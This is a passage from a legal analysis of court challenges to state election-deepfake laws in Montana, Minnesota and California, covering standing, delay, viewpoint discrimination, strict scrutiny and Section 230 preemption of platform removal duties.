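This seems right. As Schulman told KTVQ, Gallus's declaration covered only the three old mailers, and Bartel planned to send more before the general election. Gallus's opinion also could not stop an angry candidate from filing a new complaint or suing Bartel directly. His office had kept the first complaint open for well over three months, which made it hard for the state to argue that the answer had been clear all along.

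The state also argued that Bartel had waited too long, because he sued in May but did not request a preliminary injunction until 17 July. His lawyers replied that he had no reason to hurry, because the law would not restrict him again until the autumn and the advertising he wanted to publish was for the November election.

### Viewpoint discrimination

Watters found that SB 25 discriminated by content and viewpoint. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute had argued that the law allowed flattering fakes of Donald Trump praying or playing professional football, but not a hostile one of him in a fascist's uniform. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) likewise described it as a law about "negative political ads".

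Monforton and Schulman say that the state did not dispute this. It could have, because SB 25 also covers fakes that are meant to "deceive a voter". If a campaign faked a photograph of its candidate receiving a medal for bravery, hoping that voters would believe it, the law would appear to require a label even though the picture flatters the candidate.

The law seems one-sided about pictures that nobody is supposed to believe. A hostile metaphor may qualify as a deepfake because its maker wants to injure somebody's reputation, while a flattering one qualifies only if its maker wants to deceive. Bartel's mailers were hostile metaphors, so the finding suits his case. It is less convincing for fakes meant to be believed, which were the legislature's reason for acting.

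Even without the finding of viewpoint discrimination, the state would probably have had to show that the law was narrowly tailored. It tried to avoid that test by arguing, as California and Hawaii had, that *Moody v. NetChoice* required the plaintiffs to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweighed its legitimate ones.

Before the hearing in Montana's case, the Ninth Circuit had given challengers a strong argument. In *Imperial Sovereign Court v. Knudsen* (2026), which concerned a different Montana law, the court said that if a content-based restriction fails strict scrutiny, "the analysis ends" and the law is invalid on its face. Under that rule, Judge Park could have skipped the weighing she did in the Hawaii case.

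### Tailoring

Watters accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The plaintiffs had first argued that only preventing corruption counted as a compelling interest, but they conceded the point in their reply. Watters found that SB 25 was not narrowly tailored to protecting elections.

The plaintiffs had given the judge several reasons to block the law, starting with the legislature's lack of evidence. Ellis told a committee in January 2025 that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana", but that people knew they were coming. The bill's sponsor in the House said, "I think AI confuses everybody." Another representative talked about legislators defending their honour, which the plaintiffs took as a sign of the law's real purpose. One legislator's remark is weak evidence of what the rest wanted. The legislature's lack of evidence is a bigger problem for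 Montana, which had the burden of proof. But a legislature that waits for a local deepfake may be too late to respond to it.

The state cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire as an example of the danger. Monforton and Schulman replied that New Hampshire had charged the alleged organiser with voter suppression, and that Montana also had a law against interfering with people's votes. But a jury acquitted the organiser in June 2025. Montana's law, as the plaintiffs describe it, prohibits force, coercion, threats and "undue influence", and does not clearly cover a familiar voice politely telling people to stay at home.

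The two sides also argued about counterspeech. To defend its definition against the charge of vagueness, the state said that reasonable people could tell "in the vast majority of cases" whether something was a deepfake. Monforton and Schulman replied that counterspeech should then work very well. But the state was apparently talking about whether people could apply the legal definition, not whether they could spot a fake that arrived in the mail. A lawyer who knows how a picture was made can apply the definition even if no voter can tell that the picture is fake.

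An investigator from the commissioner's office had told legislators that the office would probably need outside experts to determine whether disputed material was AI-generated. The plaintiffs cited this as evidence that the law was vague. It also somewhat supports the state's position on counterspeech, because a candidate may find it hard to prove that a picture is fake if the regulator needs an expert to tell.

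In this case the targets responded. Albus told Drew that some of the House Bill 9 money had gone to an arts council in his area, and that he had voted against all the session's bills on "gender ideology". Drew reported in the *Daily Montanan* that Bartel had voted for the grants too. This was an effective rebuttal of the mailers' text, but it reached people who read the news, not necessarily those who had received the mailers.

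Montana also pointed out that many other states had passed similar laws. The plaintiffs replied, correctly, that the Supreme Court had struck down widely copied laws before. The number of similar laws shows that legislators consider deepfakes a problem, but it does not show that a particular solution is narrowly tailored.

### An injunction for two plaintiffs

The plaintiffs asked Watters to block the law for everyone or, failing that, to protect their own past and planned speech. She protected only Bartel and his committee, citing *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the reach of injunctions. Her objections to SB 25 applied beyond Bartel's mailers, but other speakers in Montana still had to obey the law.

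The order came in time for Bartel, who had asked to be free to speak by early October. Lutey reported that the ruling cleared the way for the advertisements Bartel had planned in legislative races. His lawyers' reply mentions one that accuses Senator Dunwell of voting to raise the gas tax. Bartel may still have faced some risk of a private lawsuit from a candidate, as satirists did in California.

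AI Challenge Watch still listed the case as active after the injunction, with no final judgment on whether SB 25 is valid.

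## Why could Minnesota still enforce its ban?

Minnesota's deepfake law is harsher in several respects than the laws that federal judges blocked in California, Hawaii and Montana. It is a criminal ban that does not mention labels or satire, and a state politician who breaks it can lose office. The law stayed in force because the only plaintiff with standing in the main challenge asked for a preliminary injunction too late. Two courts turned her down for that reason, without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

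### What section 609.771 prohibits

Minnesota's current statute, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, covers images, audio and video "so realistic" that a reasonable person would falsely believe somebody said or did what they show. A deepfake must also depend substantially on technical means rather than on someone's skill at impersonation. A deepfake made with ordinary editing software can therefore be illegal, but a skilled mimic who records a fake "leak" of a candidate probably does not break the law.

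Sharing a deepfake is a crime only if the person it depicts did not consent and the sharer intends "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". The phrase "influence the result" also covers deepfakes that help a candidate, such as an unauthorised video of a film star endorsing one. That makes the law less vulnerable than California's to a charge of viewpoint discrimination. But the consent rule favours candidates, because a campaign may share a fake video of its own candidate rescuing a child from a fire, which the candidate will have agreed to.

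Minnesota's law does not require harm or a likelihood of harm. This makes the ban broader, but speakers don't have to guess how a fake would affect voters, which is what made the California and Hawaii laws vague. They have to predict only whether a reasonable person would believe the fake.

The law has no written exception for satire or news. It exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to carry a candidate's deepfake.

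The maximum penalty for a first offence is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, though a court can impose either one alone. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intends to cause violence, and five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. A convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office. Candidates for Congress do not face forfeiture, although the law protects them from deepfakes. Anyone convicted becomes ineligible for appointment to any office whose qualifications the legislature may set.

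Minnesota added forfeiture and ineligibility to its law in 2024. The original version, Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), also covered people who "reasonably should know" that something was a deepfake, whereas the amended law requires knowledge or reckless disregard.

The legislature also changed when the law applies. The 2023 law applied for 90 days before an election. The amended law applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting starts before a primary or general election. The amendment removed the old 90-day period before elections, although both courts described the change as an expansion. Absentee voting starts 46 days before an election, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *ICYMI*, so in 2026 the voting periods ran from 26 June to the primary on 11 August and from 18 September to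 the general election on 3 November. The 2023 wording would have covered 13 May to 3 November without a break. A deepfake released at the end of August 2026 was probably legal, unless a convention or a special election was coming up.

### Why the satirist could not sue

Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, sued Minnesota on 27 September 2024, ten days after he sued California. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted Elon Musk's copy of the video, joined him as a plaintiff. They named as defendants Attorney General Keith Ellison and the attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives. In the complaint, which the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) filed for them, they said that Franson was running for re-election and risked losing her eligibility for office.

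On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block the law while the case proceeded (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She first considered whether the law covered anything the plaintiffs had posted. The Supreme Court has described parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person, while Minnesota defines a deepfake as something a reasonable person would believe. Provinzino concluded that the same content cannot meet both definitions, so the law's definition "categorically excludes" parody without mentioning it.

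Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in the titles of his videos, and their YouTube pages carried a notice about edited or digitally generated content. Provinzino thought no reasonable person would believe videos with those labels were real. If the law did not cover his videos, Kohls had no reason to fear its enforcement and therefore lacked standing to challenge it.

Franson's posts had no such labels. One was a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms had flown off, and Provinzino was "quite confident" that nobody would believe it. The Harris video was less clear-cut. The state argued that the imitation Harris's statements were too implausible to fool anyone. But the state's own expert had written that people often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and Provinzino thought a claim might be much more persuasive in a deepfake than in writing. She also noted that Governor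 Newsom, Senator Amy Klobuchar and the leader of Public Citizen had all considered Musk's post realistic. Franson's repost was therefore arguably illegal, which was enough for standing.

The Douglas County attorney declared that he was not investigating anyone under the law and had no present plans to threaten enforcement. Provinzino gave this no weight because the county attorney could change his mind. Gallus, Montana's election regulator, promised to dismiss the complaints there, but that did not succeed either.

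The Eighth Circuit agreed about both plaintiffs on 9 February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) also rejected two other arguments from Kohls. Kohls said he posted unlabelled videos too, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He also said the law would cost him income by scaring people out of sharing his work, but he had not shown that anyone had been deterred, and X users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

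Kohls may be able to fill these gaps, since Colloton allowed the trial court to consider new evidence about his standing. The easiest way would be to show that he posts, or plans to post, realistic fakes without a label, so the deepfake law could encourage him to make them.

### Does the ruling protect satire?

Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), their lawyers objected that the panel had invented an exception for labelled parody. The statute's test is how realistic a recording is, and the word "PARODY" appeared in the video's title on YouTube, not in the recording. They also warned that the legislature could amend the law to remove the exception and punish satirists.

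The Southeastern Legal Foundation's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported them with a second argument about the text. The definition refers to technical means and leaves out human impersonators, so the brief reads "realistic" as a matter of how convincing the sound and picture are. A joke told in a perfect copy of Harris's voice would still be realistic in that sense. (One of the brief's authors had previously represented Kohls and Franson in the case.)

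The state's side reads the ruling as limiting the law. States United, which represented Ellison for free in the appeal, writes in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the trial judge held that the law does not apply to clearly unbelievable content such as parody or satire. On this view, Kohls lost the motion but gained most of what a satirist would want, because two federal courts have said his labelled videos are legal.

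The narrower reading is a reasonable interpretation of the statute. The definition depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and people consider titles and captions when deciding what to believe. California's AB 2839 would have been harder to read this way because it required a label of a certain size on satire, which implied that satire with a smaller label was illegal.

But the reading gives satirists limited protection. A federal court's interpretation of a state law does not bind Minnesota's courts, which would hear any prosecution. The reading also does not help a comedian who thinks a label ruins the joke. Neither opinion specifies how prominent a label must be. A title on a web page was enough for Kohls, but it is unclear whether a website's reputation for satire would be enough without one.

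The larger problem is that people can repost a video without its title. Kohls is safe, but somebody who shares an unlabelled copy of his video may be committing a crime. The recklessness requirement protects people who honestly believe the video is real, so those most at risk are those who understood that it was parody. A person who wants to deceive voters could also title a fake "parody" and wait for others to spread it without the title. A court might refuse to treat that as parody, but neither opinion contains a test for telling the difference.

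The objectors have the better argument on standing. The Supreme Court asks whether a law *arguably* covers what a plaintiff wants to say, and a governor and a senator had found this video misleading. Colloton quoted that test but then said outright that labelled parodies "are not deep fakes under the statute". Provinzino herself wrote in December 2025, in a separate suit by X Corp., that it was "not entirely clear" whether plaintiffs in the Eighth Circuit must show that a law actually covers their speech or only that it arguably does. The Eighth Circuit could have settled that question, but it denied rehearing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

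### Sixteen months

Franson had standing but lost her request for an injunction because she waited too long to make it. Walz signed the law on 26 May 2023, and Franson did not ask for an injunction until 11 October 2024. Courts treat a long unexplained delay as a sign that the harm is not urgent, and so not irreparable.

Franson said she had not understood how broad the law was until July 2024, when she saw another legislator's post about it. Provinzino did not accept this from someone who had voted for the bill, and noted that Kohls had sued California on the day its law was signed. Her second reason, that Franson's injury was partly "self-inflicted" because of her vote, is weaker because legislators often vote for bills with parts they dislike or have not thought through. According to the lawyers' page, this provision sat between two measures against deepfake pornography. Colloton used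 the vote only as evidence that Franson had known about the law.

It is less clear that sixteen months is the right figure. Franson's standing depended on a video that did not exist until July 2024. Provinzino mentioned that Franson had shared "fake memes" as early as 2021, but did not say that any of them was realistic. The appeals court treated them as content that the law would arguably have covered. If Franson had sued in 2023 over memes like the picture of Walz's arms, the state would have said that she lacked standing, and would probably have been right.

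The 2024 amendments could also explain Franson's delay. Colloton answered that they changed only the timing and the penalties. They also changed the mental-state requirement, as Provinzino had noted, but that does not help Franson because the new requirement is easier on speakers. The new penalty is more relevant, because a legislator might accept a small risk of a $1,000 fine but not of losing her seat. Forfeiture took effect on 1 July 2024, and she waited a little over three months after that. Provinzino replied that Franson had never said the amendments changed her view of whether the law covered her speech. That is true, but the size of a punishment also affects whether people dare to speak.

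In the rehearing petition, Franson's lawyers argued more broadly that a ban on criticising the government does as much harm in its tenth year as in its first, so delay should count only when it is too late to prevent the harm. They cited a Ninth Circuit case in which the court did not treat delay as decisive, even though the plaintiff sought an injunction twenty years after the law's enactment. Colloton relied instead on *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), in which the Supreme Court expected reasonable diligence even from plaintiffs with First Amendment claims. In other cases, the Court has said that losing free-speech rights even briefly is irreparable harm, but Colloton noted that those cases did not involve delay.

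The difference between the circuits may have affected which laws survived until the election. In Montana, which is in the Ninth Circuit, Judge Watters protected Dan Bartel even though the state objected that he had waited from May to July.

Delay matters much less to a permanent injunction because it does not depend on urgency in the same way. The Babylon Bee sued Hawaii about eleven months after Act 191 became law and won a permanent injunction less than eight months later. Kohls and Franson instead appealed and agreed to pause their trial-court case during the appeal. Their lawyer told the Eighth Circuit that they wanted guidance on the constitutional questions. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give, and that they could probably have come close to a final ruling in the year they spent on the appeal.

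Provinzino's ruling has already affected another case about AI. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law against AI tools that generate nude or sexual images of people. The AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Judge Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on 31 July, citing *Kohls* to support the point that xAI could have sued when the law was enacted. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the court also refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, partly because of the delay and partly because it thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply". Since xAI had waited less than three months, anyone who wants to block a Minnesota law before it takes effect would be wise to sue almost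 at once.

### What the August 2026 ruling means for the ban

Six months after *Kohls*, a different Eighth Circuit panel ruled against Minnesota's ban on false information about voting. *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (Stras, 2026) held that false political speech receives strict scrutiny. Provinzino has to follow that holding, and a deepfake of a candidate shared to influence an election is almost certainly false political speech. Minnesota will therefore have to prove that its deepfake ban is narrowly tailored.

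The two laws differ in ways that help the state on some points and hurt it on others.

| | False voting information, section 211B.075 | Deepfakes, section 609.771 |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker must know | That the information is materially false | That the item is a deepfake, or reckless disregard of whether it is |
| What the speaker must intend | To keep someone from voting | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
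| What the law covers | Information in any form | Realistic media made by technical means, without the depicted person's consent |
| Who can go to court to stop the speech | The attorney general, county attorneys and anyone injured | The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted, and candidates who are injured or likely to be |
| What a successful civil suit can bring | A court order, damages, costs and a civil penalty | A court order or other non-monetary relief |

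Two points favour the state. Whether Harris recorded certain words is a question of fact rather than legal interpretation, and the state cannot simply contact everyone who has seen a video. Provinzino's reading of the law also helps the state, because if parody is outside the ban, the state can say that it punishes only fakes that people would believe.

In other respects the deepfake law is more vulnerable to challenge. Almost everybody who talks about a candidate during a campaign wants to influence the result, so requiring that intent excludes much less speech than requiring an intent to keep people from voting. The deepfake law also covers recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Stras called the threat of criminal punishment one of the least tailored ways to pursue a government's aims, and repeat offenders face up to five years in prison under section 609.771.

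The deepfake law lets fewer people sue, excluding ordinary viewers, and does not allow damages. But Stras feared lawsuits from political opponents in particular, and the law does let candidates sue.

The provision on court orders looks weakest. It allows an order against anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law, which is nearly the same as the "reasonable basis" standard that Stras rejected. It also has no safeguard against an order that outlasts the election. Minnesota courts normally try to keep the valid parts of a statute, so the criminal ban could survive even if this provision were struck down.

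Stras was not ruling on deepfakes, but the criminal ban looks considerably harder to defend than it did in February.

### Waiting for X Corp.

The Eighth Circuit left Provinzino free to reconsider whether Kohls has standing, decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and grant Franson a permanent injunction despite the delay. Provinzino wrote in her January 2025 order that a decision on Franson's constitutional claims "will eventually be made".

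According to the lawyers' page, the case is on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s suit against the same law. X's constitutional claims earlier had to wait for the *Kohls* appeal, internetcases reported, so each case has now delayed the other. Coordination makes some sense because both suits raise the same First Amendment questions, which a single ruling could answer. But it also links the claims of Franson, whose standing two courts have confirmed, to those of X, which is still trying to establish its own. Law360 reported in September 2026 that Ellison had asked for X's amended suit to be dismissed, the latest known step in that case. By early December 2026, three and a half years after Walz signed the ban, no court appears to have ruled on whether it is constitutional.

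## Can a state make social media platforms remove election deepfakes?

States probably can't make platforms remove election deepfakes unless Congress changes Section 230. Of the laws courts have ruled on, only California's AB 2655 required platforms to take deepfakes down. Judge Mendez, who also struck down AB 2839, held in August 2025 that Section 230 overrides all of AB 2655. He did not decide whether the law also violates the First Amendment. California has appealed.

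### What AB 2655 required

The law applied to social media, video sites, search engines and other online platforms with at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. That included X and Rumble but not smaller sites such as Truth Social and Parler, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

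Enforcement normally started with a report. Each platform had to give California residents an easy way to report deceptive content, and had to respond to each report within 36 hours, saying what action, if any, it had taken. If the content met the law's conditions, the platform had to remove or label it within 72 hours of the report.

| | Removal | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fakes of candidates likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects; fakes of elections officials or elected officials likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result | The same content outside the removal period; other deceptive content in election advertisements and messages |
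| Period | 120 days before an election; for elections officials, also 60 days after | Six months before an election; for some content, also 60 days after |
| Duty | Take the content down, along with any identical or substantially similar copies | State that the content "has been manipulated and is not authentic", with a link to an explanation |

Both duties applied only if the platform knew or recklessly disregarded that the content met the conditions. AB 2655 defined deceptive content almost exactly as AB 2839 did, but it exempted satire and parody without requiring a label. The law did not define satire or parody.

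A candidate, elected official or elections official who had reported content to a platform could sue if the platform missed a deadline or if they disagreed with its response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. Ordinary viewers could report content but not sue. Courts had to give these cases priority, but they could only order a platform to comply, not award damages.

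Under AB 2655, a platform risked a lawsuit for leaving up an illegal post but risked nothing for removing a legal one, because nobody could use the law to get a wrongly removed post restored. The American Civil Liberties Union warned legislators that platforms would remove too much. Copyright law creates a similar incentive, because websites protect themselves from liability by removing material after a complaint, but it lets users send a counter-notice to get a post back.

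The platforms also said they could not make so many decisions accurately. X Corp. told the Ninth Circuit that its users publish about 170 billion posts a year and filed more than 224 million reports in the first half of 2024. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day. Rumble relies on human reviewers and knows of no software that can tell whether a video is materially deceptive.

Some of their complaints are overstated. Mendez accepted that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, but X's breakdown of that number includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law treated as elections officials. Rumble's lawyers say the 36-hour deadline made the 72-hour one irrelevant because a platform would have to decide before it could answer, but the law seems to have allowed a platform to answer that it had not acted yet.

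Deciding what counts as a deepfake could be difficult, though. In August 2024 the account Kamala HQ posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, saying that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". Vance did say the words in the clip, but the cut changed their meaning. A reviewer at X would have had three days to decide whether the edit made the clip a deepfake.

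### How Section 230 overrides a state law

If a newspaper prints a letter that defames somebody, the victim can sue both the newspaper and the writer. Online, Section 230 usually leaves the victim with a claim only against the writer. Under its main clause, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Congress wanted websites to be able to moderate content without fear of lawsuits over what they missed.

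The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and Section 230 expressly bars liability under any state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section". Section 230 makes an exception for federal criminal law but not for state criminal law.

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied a three-part test. Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if (1) the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, (2) the claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and (3) someone else provided the information. California accepts that AB 2655 meets the first and third conditions. The dispute is over whether the law treated platforms as publishers.

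Courts answer that by looking at what duty the defendant had and where it came from. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She said Yahoo promised to remove them and then failed to. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for negligently leaving the profiles up, because deciding whether to remove content is what publishers do. But she could sue over the alleged promise, because it created a duty separate from Yahoo's role as a publisher.

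### Mendez's ruling

Mendez read his decision aloud at a hearing on 5 August 2025. He said of the platforms, "They don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

The removal duty was the easiest part of AB 2655 to resolve because it made a platform liable for failing to take down a user's post, which is close to the negligence claim that failed in *Barnes*.

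Section 230 was harder to apply to labelling. Mendez reasoned that adding a label is similar to editing, because it changes how a post appears. But in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website could have met its duty without changing what its users had posted. A platform could arguably label a video without changing it, and the user did not write the label. A state that required only labels might therefore do better under Section 230, although the platform could still object to compelled speech.

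Mendez held that the reporting duty also treated platforms as publishers, because the purpose of the reports was to trigger removal or labelling. He separately rejected the duty under another clause of Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for "any action taken" to give people the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. He thought that a reporting tool was such a means, and AB 2655 let the state sue a platform whose tool it found inadequate.

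This reading seems strained. The clause protects companies that provide filters, such as the security firm Kaspersky, which another company sued for blocking its software. AB 2655 penalised platforms that did not provide a reporting tool, and such a platform has taken no action for the clause to protect. This problem may not affect the result, because without the removal and labelling duties, a platform would only have to reply to reports.

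Mendez concluded that no part of the law could remain in effect on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted a challenge under Section 230. The original bill included a sentence stating that it would not affect platforms' rights under that statute, but legislators deleted it in March 2024.

The judgment of 20 August protects only X and Rumble, but in a later agreement state officials promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, a term that covers sites such as Facebook and YouTube. In return, The Babylon Bee, Rickert and Kohls agreed that Mendez need not rule on their free-speech claims. He approved the agreement on 28 August. It ends if the Ninth Circuit vacates the Section 230 judgment.

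The agreement binds Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Weber, but apparently not the candidates and local prosecutors who could also sue. A platform facing such a suit could raise Section 230 as a defence, but losing on that defence early could be expensive. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta*, a case about the design of social media, that a company whose Section 230 defence fails cannot appeal until the trial court finishes the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF objected that under Section 230 no inconsistent claim "may be brought" at all. The ruling does not prevent California's appeal over AB 2655, because that appeal follows a final judgment.

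### California's case for reversal

Bonta's office asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate the law, as MediaPost's *California To Court* reported. X, Rumble and the satirists filed their answers on 11 March. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs supporting them, including one from NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have heard argument or ruled in the appeal, No. 25-6138.

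California's main argument, as X and Rumble quote it, is that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers. The state reasons that being a publisher means making editorial choices, and that platforms had "no editorial discretion" under the law because they had to remove or label any reported deepfake that met its conditions.

X replies that this gets Section 230 backwards, because a state that could avoid the statute by leaving platforms no choice could order them to remove "excessively violent" posts or anything else it disliked. X is right, since the state's theory would protect platforms from laws that leave them some choice but not from laws that leave them none. This looks like the weakest part of California's case.

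The state also argues that AB 2655 only required platforms to respond to reports, not to search for deepfakes. It relies on a passage in *Calise* about duties to "monitor third-party content". X answers that platforms did have to identify copies of anything they had removed, and that monitoring is only one of the activities Section 230 protects. *Barnes* supports X because the negligence claim failed even though Yahoo already knew about the fake profiles.

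California also argued that a platform's duty came from AB 2655 itself, not from the platform's role as a publisher. But every state statute creates a duty to obey it, so this reasoning would leave Section 230 with almost no effect on state legislation. In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a claim under California's unfair-competition statute while allowing claims for breach of contract.

The comparison with bookshops is more promising for the state. Defamation law traditionally treats a bookshop as a distributor, which, unlike a publisher, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory. California says AB 2655 treated platforms like distributors, since they had to act only once they knew about a deepfake.

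X objects that the law also covered reckless disregard. This objection is weak because recklessness is harder to prove than the "reason to know" that can make a bookshop liable. X's better argument is that most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that Section 230 also protects distributors. The Ninth Circuit has not decided the question, as X acknowledges. If it ruled for California on this ground, it would disagree with that majority and would have to explain why Yahoo was immune even after Barnes had complained.

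California warns that Mendez's approach threatens state laws against child sexual abuse material and advertisements for illegal goods. Alliance Defending Freedom points out that the Ninth Circuit has allowed some claims about such content. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), however, one claim survived because the duty it relied on did not require Twitter to monitor or remove anything. A state law that ordered platforms to remove illegal content could well face the same objection as AB 2655. California has identified a real problem with Section 230, but changing it is up to Congress.

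### The argument from Moody v. NetChoice

An appeals court can uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge did not rule on. Rumble and the satirists have asked the Ninth Circuit to do so by holding that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. X supports their request but did not argue the point.

They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. California, by contrast, wanted platforms to carry less speech. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for lower courts to weigh each law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones, and states have since demanded the same weighing in the deepfake cases. But the Court also wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print.

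Rumble says it removes pornography, racist content and incitement to violence, but leaves up political speech that does not break its rules. It says it does not label posts because it does not want to express a view about them. AB 2655 would have required Rumble to remove videos it wanted to keep and label others with the state's words.

Platforms challenging state regulation argue that choosing which posts to show is their own speech. This may seem to conflict with their defense under Section 230 when they are sued, that users' posts are not their speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations, because they were TikTok's own speech.

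But both positions can be true. A newspaper expresses itself by printing a reader's letter, even though the reader wrote it. AB 2655 also covered posts that a platform hosted, whether or not it recommended them to anyone.

In California, X describes decisions about deepfakes as the core of a publisher's work, but in Minnesota it told the court that it mostly leaves the problem to users, who can add corrections and replies. The Minnesota statement is a difficulty for X because, under *Moody*, a platform that exercises little judgement of its own has a weaker claim that a removal law interferes with its expression. Rumble has a stronger claim on this point because it has written rules and people to enforce them.

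According to Rumble's lawyers, California conceded before Mendez that AB 2655 regulates speech by content, affects platforms' expression and must pass strict scrutiny. AB 2655 was narrower than AB 2839 in some ways, because it exempted unlabelled satire and did not let every viewer sue. But it was broader in another, because it required platforms to take down a fake even if the person who posted it honestly believed it was real, while AB 2839 applied only to people who acted with malice.

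California probably has to win on Section 230 and then on free speech to enforce the law. If the Ninth Circuit rejects Mendez's reading of Section 230 and does not rule on free speech, the case will return to him, and he has already held that a very similar definition of deceptive content covers too much protected speech.

### X Corp. v. Ellison

X sued Minnesota over its election deepfake ban on 23 April 2025, although the law does not mention platforms. The company asked for a permanent injunction, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230, PYMNTS reported. It said the law gave platforms "enormous incentives" to censor protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Sues Minnesota Over State Law Regulating Election Deepfakes* (2025).

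Judge Provinzino let the Section 230 claim continue while the constitutional claims were on hold for the *Kohls* appeal. In July 2025 she invited both sides to seek a ruling on the written pleadings, internetcases reported, and X did so in August.

On 2 December the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim for lack of standing, without deciding whether the federal statute overrides Minnesota's. A person breaks the Minnesota law only by sharing a deepfake with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The judge found that X had not shown it ever did this and wrote that its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She also wrote that X, by its own account, "is agnostic about a user's motivation", and so was unlikely to break the law.

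X thus lost the claim because of its neutrality, but that neutrality also gives it a good defence. If X leaves a deepfake up after a candidate reports it, X knows about the fake but does not necessarily want to sway the election. On this reading, which does not bind Minnesota's own courts, the law puts much less pressure on platforms than X suggests in its complaint.

To have standing based on its own conduct, X would have to show that it intends to share deepfakes to influence elections, and few companies would want to admit that in court. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on Ellison's request to dismiss X's amended complaint or on the constitutional claims.

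### A duty on the speaker or on the platform

Suppose an anonymous account posts a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe, and thousands of people share it. Under a law like Minnesota's, a prosecutor has to find the person behind the account and prove what they knew and intended. If that person lives abroad, the prosecutor may never reach them, and even a conviction would not remove the copies. Under AB 2655, the candidate could have reported the video and expected the platform to remove it within three days, wherever its maker lived.

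Requiring platforms to remove deepfakes is attractive because it is fast, but it is fast partly because the person who posted the video has no say. Someone accused under a law that targets speakers can tell a court that the video is genuine or a parody, and the state has to prove otherwise. Under AB 2655, a platform would have decided on the basis of a complaint, perhaps from the poster's political opponent, and the poster had no right to reply. Nobody could have sued Kohls under AB 2655 for his Harris parody, but a platform could have removed it during the campaign without a judge ever seeing it.

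Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so it can cover some speakers too. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that it protected a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A person who shares another's deepfake might therefore have a Section 230 defence against a state law aimed at speakers, even a criminal one, because the statute's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. The deepfake's maker would not have this defence, because the content is their own. No ruling on an election deepfake law has so far depended on this question.

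States still have some influence over platforms. Section 230 does not stop a platform from removing deepfakes voluntarily. After *Barnes* and *Calise*, a user may also be able to hold a company to a promise to remove them, but only if the company made a specific one.

Congress has more power than a state because Section 230 would not override a federal removal requirement. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. A similar federal law on election deepfakes would avoid the Section 230 problem but would still face the First Amendment problem.

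## Does the evidence support the courts' trust in counterspeech?

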